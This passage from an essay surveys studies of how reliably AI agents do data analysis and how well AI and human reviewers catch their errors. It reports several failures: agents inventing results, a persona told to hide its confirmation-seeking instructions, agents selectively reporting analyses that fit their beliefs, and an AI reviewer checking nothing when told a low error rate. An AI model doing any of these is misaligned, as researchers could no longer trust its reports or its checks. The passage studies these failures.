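Research that people do by hand is also full of errors, so these error rates need a human baseline. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan, who both later worked on the study with Kirgis, found 329 papers in 17 fields affected by data leakage, according to *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026). Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into a model's training and makes the model look more accurate than it is.

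A common form of leakage is easy to introduce by accident. Researchers often rescale their data by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If they compute both from all the data before setting some aside for testing, the rescaled training data carry a little information about the test set. The code runs normally, and the accuracy may rise only slightly.

The count of 329 papers shows that leakage is widespread, but not what share of papers have it. Samsonau cites other work that gives rates. In one meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, 45% had used procedures consistent with leakage, and in a sample of articles from the journal *Science*, other researchers could reproduce the computations of only 26%. An older experiment compared the results of independent programs for the same algorithms. The results should have matched to six significant figures, but by the end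 they agreed to only one.

Samsonau also built a tool in which a small language model reads research code and looks for 66 known mistakes. The tool examined code from 32 published papers and found at least one apparent mistake in 24 of them. In one repository, the program accepts a random seed, a number that should make its random choices repeatable, but never uses it. Another AI model, not a person, confirmed the findings, and many of them were minor. Of the 21 warnings that the tool rated critical, only five were confirmed.

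No study has yet put AI-written and human-written research code through the same audit, so we can't say which has more errors. METR's study comes closest, but its human patches had already been reviewed. AIs and people both make silent errors, though a person who writes her own analysis may notice some of them while writing it.

### Sorting errors by the check that finds them

Some of the errors in these audits take much more work to find than others. The table sorts them by the easiest check that would probably catch each one, starting with the checks that usually take the least human time.

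| Check | Errors it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Crashes, missing packages, faulty computing environments | Every error that lets the code finish |
| A unit test, which gives one piece of code an input with a known answer | The scoring function that always returned 0.0 | Faults on inputs that nobody thought to test, such as an attacker's command |
| A sanity baseline, which compares the result with what chance or a simple method would give, or with the best score possible | An accuracy of 97% where the ceiling is 70% | Errors that leave a believable score |
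| Reading the code and logs | A lookup table of test answers, an undisclosed change of dataset, leakage through rescaling, an unused random seed | Errors that the reader doesn't know to look for |
| Replication with new data or independently written code | A method that won through luck on the test set | Mistakes that both versions share |

A given error can belong in several rows. A sanity baseline would also have caught the scoring bug, since a model guessing at random would have received the same perfect loss. A lookup table that scores 100% looks suspicious, but one that covered only a tenth of the questions might raise a score by a few points and be caught only by reading the code.

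Agents already do the checks in the first row. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, they dealt with nearly all the crashes. When repeating one experiment seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Agents can also write unit tests and baselines, though the agent that misunderstood its labels might have repeated the misunderstanding in a test. A person can guard against this by choosing the test inputs and working out the answers herself, which would have taken a minute for the scoring bug.

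Reading the code takes longer, and AI has only partly reduced that time so far. Samsonau's tool scans a file in about one to two and a half minutes, but 38% of its warnings on the first set of published code were wrong or uncertain, and someone has to sort through the warnings. Luo and colleagues found that the failures in their audit were much easier to detect with the logs and code than from the finished paper. Replication is usually the slowest check, though it takes less time when the researcher has set aside some data for it.

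The two papers failed because of faults that don't fit in any row of the table. Rerunning the second agent's experiments, with its code or newly written code, would have shown again that the signals it tried did not work. Only a checker who knew what else was worth trying would have seen that this result could not support the paper's conclusion.

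## Repeated analyses of the same data by AI

A data analysis can mislead without containing any indisputable error like the bugs in those audits. The analyst chooses how to clean the data, what to exclude, which covariates (variables to adjust for) to include, and which estimator (method of calculation) to use. Each choice may be defensible, so a reviewer may find nothing to correct even though the choices together determine the conclusion.

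### Two sensible exclusion rules

Suppose the researcher who suspects that a language model gives more false answers to long questions has fixed her scoring script so that it no longer counts refusals as false answers. She asks the model 1,000 short and 1,000 long questions. Experts dispute the answer key for some of them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Short questions | Long questions |
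|---|---|---|
| Model refused | 100 | 400 |
| Model answered, answer key disputed | 200 (40 scored false) | 200 (70 scored false) |
| Model answered, answer key clear | 700 (140 scored false) | 400 (80 scored false) |

One agent excludes the refusals because they contain no answer to score. It finds false answers to 180 of 900 short questions (20%) and 150 of 600 long ones (25%), so the model looks worse on long questions. Another agent keeps the refusals but excludes the disputed questions because their scores are unreliable. It finds false answers to 140 of 800 short questions (17.5%) and 80 of 800 long ones (10%), so the model looks better on long questions. Both differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. An agent that applied both rules would find false answers to 20% of the questions in each group.

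The reversal comes mainly from the refusals. Excluding them gives the rate of false answers among the questions the model answers, while keeping them gives the rate among all questions asked. The researcher's original question could mean either, so checking the code can't show which rate she needs.

### The same instructions, different numbers

Human analysts also disagree with each other. In a many-analyst study, several analysts independently use the same data to answer one question. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe a well-known example in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In another such study, 73 teams examined the same question about immigration policy, and their estimates also varied widely. Researchers seldom run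 these studies because they can take years to coordinate, but AI systems make them easy to run.

AI analyses vary even when the instructions stay the same. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models twelve years of government appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to write code that identified reappointments, calculated each organisation's yearly reappointment rate and tested whether the rate was related to the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander ran each combination of model, prompting style and temperature ten times, for 480 attempts in all. Temperature controls how readily a model departs from the most probable next word. Runs with identical settings produced different estimates, even at temperature zero.

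Some failures were obvious. When Google's Gemini Flash 3 had to write a separate script for each step, every attempt stopped at the second step because of a wrong file path. The attempts that finished almost always produced files with the right columns and data types, but the numbers in them could still differ. The scripts differed in how they broke ties when sorting records and how they treated missing organisation names, and they sometimes left out whole files. Leaving out a file is an error, but the instructions left some of the other choices open.

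Most runs found no significant relationship, as the human analysis had, though the estimates varied in size and sign. A few would have led a reader to report a significant relationship. The test used only one dataset, and the models wrote their code without seeing any results. Agents that can see their results might avoid some of these differences.

### Changing the model or the persona

Bertran and colleagues let their agents explore the data, run code and revise it for up to an hour. Each agent had one of three tasks: the red-card question, a question about television news and political views in American election surveys, or whether AI made programmers slower in METR's first trial. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate, so that the agents couldn't disagree simply by measuring different things.

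They combined the three datasets with four models (two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen series) and five personas, which are descriptions in the prompt of how the analyst should approach the work. One persona was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false and one expected it to be true. A fourth was told to look for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis. The fifth was told the same thing more forcefully, and was also told not to mention these instructions in its report.

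An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs, including the code and its output, and passed 3,303 (67%). It failed runs for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. Even among the runs that passed, estimates of the effect of television news ranged from negative to positive.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the persona most determined to find support than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on METR's data. Changing the model also shifted the conclusions, especially on the red-card and METR data. The auditor failed more than half of the runs by the two personas that sought confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of runs by the other personas. The audit reduced the differences between personas but did not remove them.

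Merely expecting the hypothesis to be true or false had a modest effect. Most of the danger in this experiment came from telling the agent to search for support. A researcher might do this without meaning harm, for example by asking the agent to "try a few more models" whenever a result disappoints her.

The auditor also made mistakes. In under 1% of analyses, an agent's conclusion about the hypothesis contradicted the direction of its own estimate, and the auditor didn't catch these cases consistently. A simple program corrected them by comparing the sign of the estimate with the prediction. The auditor failed only 18% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest share for any model. That could mean Sonnet did better work or that, as the auditor, it judged its own runs more leniently.

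### Agents that begin with opposite beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief stated in the prompt can matter much more when an agent is free to search among possible analyses. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they gave 20 agents a prompt that included a short paragraph stating one belief, and gave another 20 a paragraph stating the opposing belief. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any to reach a particular result.

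Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models per round and seeing the results before planning the next round. It then chose one of its 100 models to report. On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results on average, in line with their beliefs. Agents with a favourable view of immigration tended to report that it raises support for welfare, and those with an unfavourable view tended to report that it lowers support.

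In the logs, the two sides had nearly the same average results after the first round. Their results diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. For example, two agents saw almost the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The agent with the unfavourable view took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate and decided to adjust for them. Adjusting for country differences and reporting the simple regression with its limitations are both respectable choices.

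Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The two sides still disagreed, by about two-fifths as much as on the real data. Because the shuffled data contained no effect, this disagreement must have come from the agents' choices rather than from each side finding part of the truth.

The immigration question also allows a direct comparison between AI agents and people. In a human study of the same survey data, 42 teams had a stated view on immigration. The average estimates of the two camps differed by 0.028. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share, measured in percentage points, support for welfare changed by 2.8 percentage points more in one camp's estimates than in the other's. The agents' gap was 0.020, about 72% as large, but their gap in statistical significance was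 nearly nine times the human gap.

Bertran and colleagues, by contrast, cite human studies in which analysts' prior beliefs were only weakly related to their results, and found a similarly small effect in their own agents. The agents in Miao's experiment had to fit 100 models and pick one, which gave their beliefs more chances to influence the outcome. They also ran on a newer AI model. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

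### What it means to pass a review

An AI reviewer passed 137 of Miao and colleagues' 160 reports (86%). It was built on a model from a different company than the model that did the analyses. Human reviewers with advanced training in statistics examined 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each report, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The results above come only from reports that passed the AI review.

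Analyses by agents with opposing beliefs passed review at similar rates. A pass therefore gives a reader some reason to think that an analysis has no serious flaw, but almost no reason to believe its conclusion over the opposite one. A reader who is convinced by a favourable report might have been equally convinced by an unfavourable one. Reviewing either report more carefully would not necessarily help, because she needs to know how many other analyses were possible and how their results compare.

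The reviewers saw a summary with about as much detail as a published paper, so they couldn't see the 99 models that each agent had tried but not reported. Giving them the logs would make selective reporting easier to notice, but they would then have 100 models to consider instead of one. So the review time R for a single report can be short even when the review doesn't give the researcher the answer they need.

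### A rule that claims must survive attack

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that software differs from empirical science in what repeated attempts achieve. When an agent revises a program, tests rule out versions that don't work, but revising an analysis of a fixed dataset may only produce more plausible explanations, because ruling them out would take new experiments.

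In one example, two AI agents analyzed the same American health survey data on vitamin D and depression. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, the other had to find no association, and both succeeded. The first reported that symptom scores, which run from 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The second reported scores 0.005 points higher for every 10 units (interval 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher).

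These results conflict less than they seem to. Per single unit, the first agent's estimate is −0.0045, which lies inside the second agent's interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the association the first found. Much of the difference also came from the prompts. The first agent had to use the survey's weights, which make the sample represent the population, and adjust for a long list of covariates. The second had to ignore the weights in its main model and adjust for very little. The experiment shows how easily someone can obtain a headline of "no association", but it is weaker evidence than Miao's that two sound analyses support opposite conclusions.

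Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first" standard for claims that rest on agents' analyses of existing data. Each claim should come with a record of serious attempts to refute it. An agent would look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to make the result disappear. Journals would ask for an analysis package that others can run, and encourage reviewers to use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. The claim would count as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. Researchers have always known that they should test their claims this way but often lacked the time, which is much less of an excuse now that agents can run the checks.

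In the invented example, such an attack would probably have exposed the dependence on refusals within minutes. But attacks are easy to generate and can themselves be unsound, so they need checking too. If the second vitamin D agent had been a reviewer's agent, it would have reported that the association vanishes under another specification, and someone would have had to notice that this specification ignored the survey's design.

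### Can repetition replace checking?

If agents can produce hundreds of analyses, a researcher could report the spread of results instead of relying on one. Cui and Alexander recommend repeated runs for this reason, using models from at least two companies. Bertran and colleagues want AI-generated analyses to be reported with the full spread of results and the exact prompts, since changing the prompts can shift the spread.

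A handful of runs is too few to reliably detect conflicting conclusions. If one run in ten would reach the opposite conclusion, three independent runs have a 73% chance of missing it, and 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In Miao's experiment, a run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so 29 runs would cost about $49. Many research groups could afford that for every important result.

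Miao and colleagues turn the spread into a number, which they call the *m-value*. They collect a large set of analyses that pass review, and compare the reported result with theirs:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower, share with a result as high or higher).

The m-value measures how unusual a result is among the analyses that someone might have run on the same data, whereas a p-value measures how unusual the result of one fixed analysis would be if chance alone had produced the data. One human team in the immigration study had reported an effect more than twelve standard errors below zero. That result had an m-value of 0.03, meaning that only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as negative.

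The comparison set contained 4,392 analyses and cost about $100 to produce. The middle 95% of their estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader who saw only one confidence interval would have badly underestimated the uncertainty. Repeating the analysis revealed this wider spread, which checking one analysis more carefully would not have done.

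The spread does not show which result is right, though. Of the 4,392 analyses, 71% gave a negative estimate, but that share reflects how agents tend to analyse the data, not the probability that the effect is negative. Analyses that measured immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country were much more likely to give negative estimates, and those that used new arrivals were more likely to give positive ones. If new arrivals are the right measure for the question, analyses using the other measure add no evidence, however many there are. The best analysis may even be rare, in which case its m-value would make it look suspicious.

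For the same reason, a low m-value doesn't prove that a human team selected its result. The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5% of the human results, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used kinds of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some of the excess may come from people and agents working differently.

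Agreement among agents can mislead too, since they may share a bad habit or the same flawed data. In a more specific check, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them fill in whatever the team had not written down. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices made little difference to that result. The check does not show whether the documented method was good.

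### Mapping the choices in 223 analyses

Someone who receives hundreds of analyses also has to work out why they differ. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, built a system for this and tried it on 204 of Bertran and colleagues' agent analyses of the red-card data and 19 analyses of the same data by human teams. Language models read each script and report, identify the decisions in it, and group them into *forks*. A fork is a question that each analysis can answer in only one of several ways, such as what to do with players whose skin-tone rating is missing. The system links each decision to the lines of code behind it.

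The system found 317 forks, but few analyses reached most of them. Only 17 were both seriously contested and reached by at least a quarter of analyses. This could make checking much easier, because an expert could consider 17 questions in an afternoon or two and reject a bad option without discarding otherwise sound analyses. Reviewing every combination of choices would take far too long, since even two options at each of the 17 forks would allow up to 131,072.

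About 60% of the most common decision points in the map were missing from the list of choices that Bertran and colleagues had drawn up. Reading the reports is a poor substitute for reading the code, because the system could recover only about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams' from the prose alone.

Making the map cost $804 in model use, or about $3.60 per analysis. That is more than twice what Miao and colleagues paid to run an agent, although the two figures come from different setups. All the forks that at least a quarter of analyses reached appeared again in a second, independent build, but parts of the map are unstable. When the researchers repeated only the grouping step on identical input, the total number of forks varied from about 281 to 317. Human raters also found that some forks had merged two separate choices, such as which variables to include and how to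 transform them.

The map also doesn't fully explain why the analyses disagree. A statistical model based on the forks predicted about 29% of the variation in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, and only 8% of the variation in the size of the estimated effect. In the immigration study with human analysts, the choices the organisers identified accounted for less than 5% of the variation in estimates.

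Balaji and colleagues leave the final judgment to people. Their display shows which analysis choices affect the outcome but hides the direction in which each option moves it, so users judge each option on its merits and can't pick options to get the conclusion they want. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody has yet tested whether the display helps people make better or faster judgments. The study also covers only one dataset.

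### Particle physics, where the checks already exist

Some fields have spent decades building checks that limit these choices. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues gave agents archived particle collider data and short prompts naming a quantity to measure. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, planned the analysis, wrote the code, estimated the uncertainties and drafted a report. Each of the six main analyses took roughly ten hours, including waits caused by usage limits.

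Physicists often work *blind*, settling the method before they look at the data that will decide the result. The agents had to do the same. They first developed the analysis on simulated data, where the true answer is known. They ran closure tests, which check whether the method recovers the values built into a simulation, and signal injection tests, which add an artificial signal of known size and check whether the method finds it. Next they ran the analysis on a random 10% of the real data, and the system stopped. A person received the draft, the partial results and a checklist, and had to approve the method before the agents could see the rest of the data.

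The agents in Miao's experiment saw every result before choosing what to report, which let beliefs influence their reports. Blinding prevents this. Simulation provides data with a known right answer, which most social data lack. Shuffling the immigration figures did the same in a modest way, by creating data in which the right answer was known to be zero. Physicists also share many conventions for analysis, which leaves less room for defensible disagreement.

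Eight of the agents' nine results for established quantities were within two standard deviations of the published values. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low, and the agents traced this in their report to an imperfect correction in how they had selected events. Some of the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because a measurement with a large uncertainty is consistent with a wide range of values. For example, the agents measured the rate of one Higgs boson decay as 1.20 ± 1.13 times the predicted rate, while the published figure is 1.01 ± 0.41.

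That measurement also shows how blinding can fail. After approval, the first result on the full data was 0.34, while the expected value was 1. The agent then found that it had used a rough assumption about a background process instead of a direct measurement it had already made. Correcting this moved the result to 1.20. The correction was probably right, and the shift was small compared with the uncertainty. But the agent made it after seeing a disappointing result, and it might not have looked as hard for a fault if the first result had been 1.

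Moreno and colleagues also recorded human review time, using the timestamps of saved changes to each project. Their chart separates the agents' work before approval from human review and revision afterwards. This measures checking imperfectly because the review period begins only after approval, leaves out idle gaps and ends when someone starts writing the journal version. If a physicist spent an afternoon reading without saving anything, it might barely add to the recorded time. The researchers also say they did not vet every analysis to the standard of their own publications. The recorded times therefore can't show how long it would take to make these results publishable, which is needed to calculate a speedup.

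The result that would be most valuable is the hardest to check. One analysis measured a pattern in how jets of particles split. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had measured this pattern before in collisions between electrons and positrons, so there is no published value to compare it with. The usual way to test the largest source of uncertainty is to correct the data again using a different simulation, but only one fully detailed simulation was available. Moreno and colleagues present the measurement as a candidate for other physicists to verify.

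## Experiments on what reviewers catch

The main reply to the strong form of the argument is that checking does not have to keep taking so much effort. Researchers could give reviewers better evidence, or have another AI system do the reviewing. The most informative tests of these ideas use work with known errors.

### What the reviewer gets to see

After auditing two AI systems that write research papers, Luo and colleagues tested whether another AI model could detect the failures. For each of four kinds of failure, such as training on test data, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had that failure. They told the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failure to look for and gave it rules for recognising it. The model answered yes or no for each project, based on either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

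| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Projects with the failure that it flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Projects without the failure that it flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

Half the projects had the failure, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Given only the paper, Gemini did barely better, flagging projects with the failure only slightly more often than projects without it.

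A more capable auditor might do no better, because the evidence may not be in the paper. Luo and colleagues created cases of training on test data by changing a project's code and altering its logs to match. If the paper's text stayed the same, an auditor could not detect the change from the paper alone. Accuracy on this failure rose from 45.5% to 80% when the auditor also had the logs and code, the largest gain among the four types of failure.

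The failure may occur in fewer than half of real projects. If 10% of projects had it, an auditor with the logs and code would flag about 35% of all projects, and fewer than a quarter of those flagged would have the failure. But a project that passed would have only a 3.3% chance of having it, compared with 9.6% if the auditor saw only the paper. These rates come from a small 2025 model, and newer models may make better use of the same logs.

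In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) argues that research tools should record everything an agent does, including which data support which conclusion. Scientists trust each other partly because they can question an author, who has a reputation to lose. An agent has none, and its account of its reasoning may not match what it did. Logs can partly make up for this, but they take time to read. If an agent tries 10,000 configurations overnight, a person has to search the log for something specific or have software read it.

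Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI system's explanation improves a person's decisions only as far as it lets her verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification however good the explanation is. They use this to explain why experiments with explanations have had inconsistent results. For example, an agent's paragraph about how carefully it separated the training and test data doesn't let a reviewer verify the separation, but a list of the record numbers in each set lets her search for duplicates in seconds.

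### People checking with AI's help

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu and colleagues (2023) watched data analysts check AI-generated analyses. The analysts often relied on quick sanity checks of the data. To follow how the AI had grouped records and calculated totals, they had to understand those operations themselves, and they often needed experience in data analysis. So a researcher who couldn't have done an analysis by hand may not be able to check it quickly either. The study describes how people check, but doesn't report the share of errors they miss.

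*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with social scientists, comes closer to measuring that. It assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose up to two robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the rest had ChatGPT lead the work with little human oversight.

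The teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, the assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer. ChatGPT gave the assisted teams no measurable advantage on any task. Compared with teams without AI, assisted teams found 0.7 fewer major coding errors per team and AI-led teams found 1.1 fewer, according to *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, a 2025 version of the study.

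Because Brodeur and colleagues assigned the teams at random, access to ChatGPT probably caused the assisted teams to miss more errors. Prompting ChatGPT may have taken time away from reading the code, or people may have relied on it to notice anything serious. No participants were paid for doing well, and all became co-authors regardless of how their team did, so people checking work that matters to them might look harder.

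The events took place between February and November 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound on what AI can do. Coding agents have since made that figure obsolete. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports the newer result. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a new randomised comparison of people working with and without an agent (OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4) on 20 papers in machine learning and social science. All five evaluators co-wrote the study and had experience of this kind of work, so it is a better measure of what practised users gain than of what a typical reviewer would.

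An agent can get better at reproducing results without getting better at finding errors, though. If it reruns a faulty script, it will get the same wrong number as the original paper. To find the fault, it has to detect, for instance, that the script merges two datasets incorrectly or that the code departs from the method in the article. Brodeur's trial scored the two tasks separately, and the assisted teams fell behind only on finding major errors.

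Working in a team can also make checking harder. Farach and colleagues (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, observed teams that had to write an empirical paper with tools such as Claude and ChatGPT. The teams produced material faster than they could evaluate it together. Team members also worked with the AI in private sessions, so their colleagues hadn't seen the reasoning behind the work they had to judge. This was a pilot without a comparison group, and the deadline may have caused some of these problems.

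### AI reviewers and student reviewers

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 projects from a graduate statistics course. Each project modelled a process that is only partly visible in the data, such as an epidemic known through reported cases. About five students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had assessed their reviews and combined them into one. Four agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the same reports and code. One agent had no special instructions, and the others had checklists or additional steps.

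On average, each agent raised 32% to 36% of the problems that people had raised, and most of the agents' points were missing from the human reviews. The agents were particularly good at finding silent bugs. In one epidemic model, the number of people losing their immunity should have depended on how many had recovered, but the code used the number currently infected. All four agents found this bug and the human reviewers did not, although the students could have read the code too.

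The same model had a related bug. It added people who lost their immunity to the susceptible group without removing them from the recovered group, so the total population grew. Two agents pointed this out. Another suggested a correction that would have subtracted newly recovered people as well, so a researcher who accepted it without checking would have replaced one error with another.

All four agents missed 271 of the problems that people had raised. More than half of these were about the interpretation of the statistics or the report's argument, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from a test. Others were about figures, including some with reversed time axes, or about how to improve the model. An agent might find that a model fitted badly, while a human reviewer would suggest a different structure because there were several waves of infection.

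Checklists changed what the agents found but not how much their findings overlapped with people's. In one semester, an agent with a checklist criticised about 13 of 16 projects for not comparing their model with a simpler one, a problem that the agent without instructions never raised. But only the agent without instructions noticed that another project had never rebuilt its model after adding immigration. That project had therefore almost certainly compared two versions of the old model.

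Both sets of reviews could be right despite their low overlap, because they could have identified different problems. Lee and colleagues examined several of the agents' findings in detail but did not verify them all, so the share that were correct is unknown. They also used AI to match the two sets of findings. When they inspected its matches, 75% were clearly right, 7.4% were wrong and the rest were debatable. Experienced referees might have caught more than the students did, and journal papers may contain fewer mistakes than two-week course projects.

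If the pattern holds more widely, adding an AI reviewer will improve the quality of research more than its speed. The AI would find bugs that the researcher would have missed, but she would still need to do her own review to catch the problems that only people noticed. Confirming and fixing the extra bugs would add to the assisted time, though it could save more time than that later.

### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

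An AI reviewer can also miss errors by not checking. Lijo tested this with short briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one figure at a time in the companies' official filings. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each undetected error as 600. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 ÷ 600).

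In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) contained a planted error. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, it let no errors through. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked nothing up for 29 of the drafts, and nine of the 12 errors reached the finished briefs, leaving a wrong figure in 22.5% of them. Using the stated time values, understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief to errors.

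When the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it still corrected the figure in all 20 cases. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error. Lijo cites work on AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored detection. This suggests that leaving doubtful claims about reliability out of the prompt is safer.

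The reviewer was largely following its instructions. If 3% of drafts really had contained an error, skipping the check would have lost 18 minutes on average, less than the 27 needed for a full check. A single lookup would have been better still, because it took 3 minutes and caught about a third of planted errors, which would have saved nearly 6 minutes on average. Lijo's model predicts that checking will decrease gradually as the believed error rate falls. But when he varied the stated rate, the reviewer looked up either all nine figures or none in 96% of reviews.

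This was a small experiment by a single author, and it tested only one reviewer model, whose prompt stated the prices. Lijo settled the analysis before the main run but did not register it externally. The planted errors may have been easier to catch than natural ones. He intended to compare the two, but the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate part of the experiment, having Haiku write the briefs and Sonnet review them cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone, and the review found nothing to correct.

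### Whether AI checks need checking too

Having an AI system review an agent's work may only change what people have to check, because somebody would have to check the review, then check that check, and so on. How far this regress argument holds depends on what the reviewer reports and on how its mistakes relate to the agent's.

As Leike and Christiano argue, a specific error is easier to confirm than to find. When the agent in Lee's study claimed that the immigration model had never been rebuilt, people confirmed this from two lines of the project's file, without having to trust the agent or check the rest of its review. If a reviewer raises 12 such points and each takes five minutes to confirm or dismiss, the researcher spends an hour on them, even if finding them herself would have taken days. The saving shrinks if many points are false alarms or matters of judgement.

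Running code can also make a report easier to confirm. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a system that writes code to reproduce a published analysis, runs it and compares the output with the published numbers. Anyone can rerun the code and see whether the numbers match. But when they don't, the system revises its code and tries again. It may eventually match a published number by making unreasonable choices about missing values or exclusions, so a person still has to check those choices.

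A clean report is harder to check because it contains no finding to confirm. The reviewer may have examined everything or, like Lijo's reviewer, nothing at all. A log of the reviewer's lookups would show what it examined, but not whether it missed an error there. The researcher would have to repeat the review to be sure.

She could instead rely on several reviewers if they made their mistakes independently. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and each reviewer misses a fifth of the errors. One reviewer lets errors through in 2% of drafts, two in 0.4% and three in 0.08%. Now suppose every reviewer misses the same half of the errors and a fifth of the rest. One reviewer then lets errors through in 6% of drafts and three in 5.04%, and adding more reviewers cannot get the rate below 5%.

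Lee's results look more like the case with shared blind spots. Each agent missed about two-thirds of the problems people had raised, so if the misses had been independent, all four agents would have missed about 19% of them. There were 271 problems that all four missed, or between 43% and 52% of the roughly 520 to 630 that people raised. The total is estimated from the average number of problems per project in each semester, assuming that the average for 2022, which the paper doesn't give, lies between those for 2021 and 2024. Some problems are hard for any reviewer, which would produce the same pattern. But the agents also shared a model, and using models from different companies might reduce the overlap in what they miss.

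Checking a model's work against outside evidence does more to stop the regress than getting another opinion from the model. In Lijo's experiment, both the drafter and the reviewer were Claude models, yet the reviewer corrected every error it looked up because it could find the right answer in the filings. Proof assistants can provide a similar outside check in mathematics. There is usually no such reference for the interpretation of a surprising statistical result, and most of what the agents missed in Lee's study was of this kind.

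The researcher can also measure a reviewer's reliability without repeating every review, by occasionally planting errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many the reviewer catches. This count will overstate the reviewer's reliability if real errors are subtler than the planted ones, so it makes sense to include mistakes that people have found in past work of the same type.

### How many clean audits justify dropping a check

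A different way to end the regress is to show that the work is reliable enough to use unchecked. In Lijo's model of checking, this means showing that the error rate is below the threshold at which checking stops being worth the time. A researcher can estimate the rate by auditing a sample of drafts thoroughly. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k audits all come out clean is

(1 − q)^k.

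To rule out an error rate of q or more with 95% confidence, she needs enough audits to bring this chance down to 5%. That takes about 3/q audits, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. All of them must be free of errors. She needs 352 for the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's worked example and about 67 for the 4.5% threshold in his experiment. The experiment's 140 clean briefs would be more than enough if they count as independent. Lijo points out that they came from only 20 sets of filings, which makes them weaker evidence than 140 independent briefs would be.

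If one audit finds an error, the researcher needs about 560 audits in total instead of 352 to support the same claim. The rule also assumes that audits catch every error. If they catch only half, 352 clean audits rule out only error rates above about 1.7%, and she needs twice as many to rule out rates above 0.85%.

For complex work, 352 audits would take about 640 hours at 109 minutes each, the average review time in GDPval. A company that processes thousands of similar invoices could soon recover that time. A researcher may never produce 352 analyses similar enough for one result to help predict the next, and may have to restart the count when the model or instructions change. For simple, repeated steps with low stakes, such as converting files into a standard format, 29 clean audits are enough if the tolerated error rate is 10%.

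Mo suggests matching review to the stakes and the agent's track record. Automated checks would cover routine output, and people would inspect random samples and anything suspicious, and fully review important claims. Agents with a long record in one field would need less oversight there. The audit rule gives a rough idea of how long that record must be. The researcher can keep sampling after she stops checking everything, but sampling is slow to reveal a decline. If she audits one draft in ten and the error rate rises to 5%, she will find the first error after about 200 drafts on average, by which time about nine other faulty drafts will have gone out.

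## Cases from mathematics: proofs checked by people and by machines

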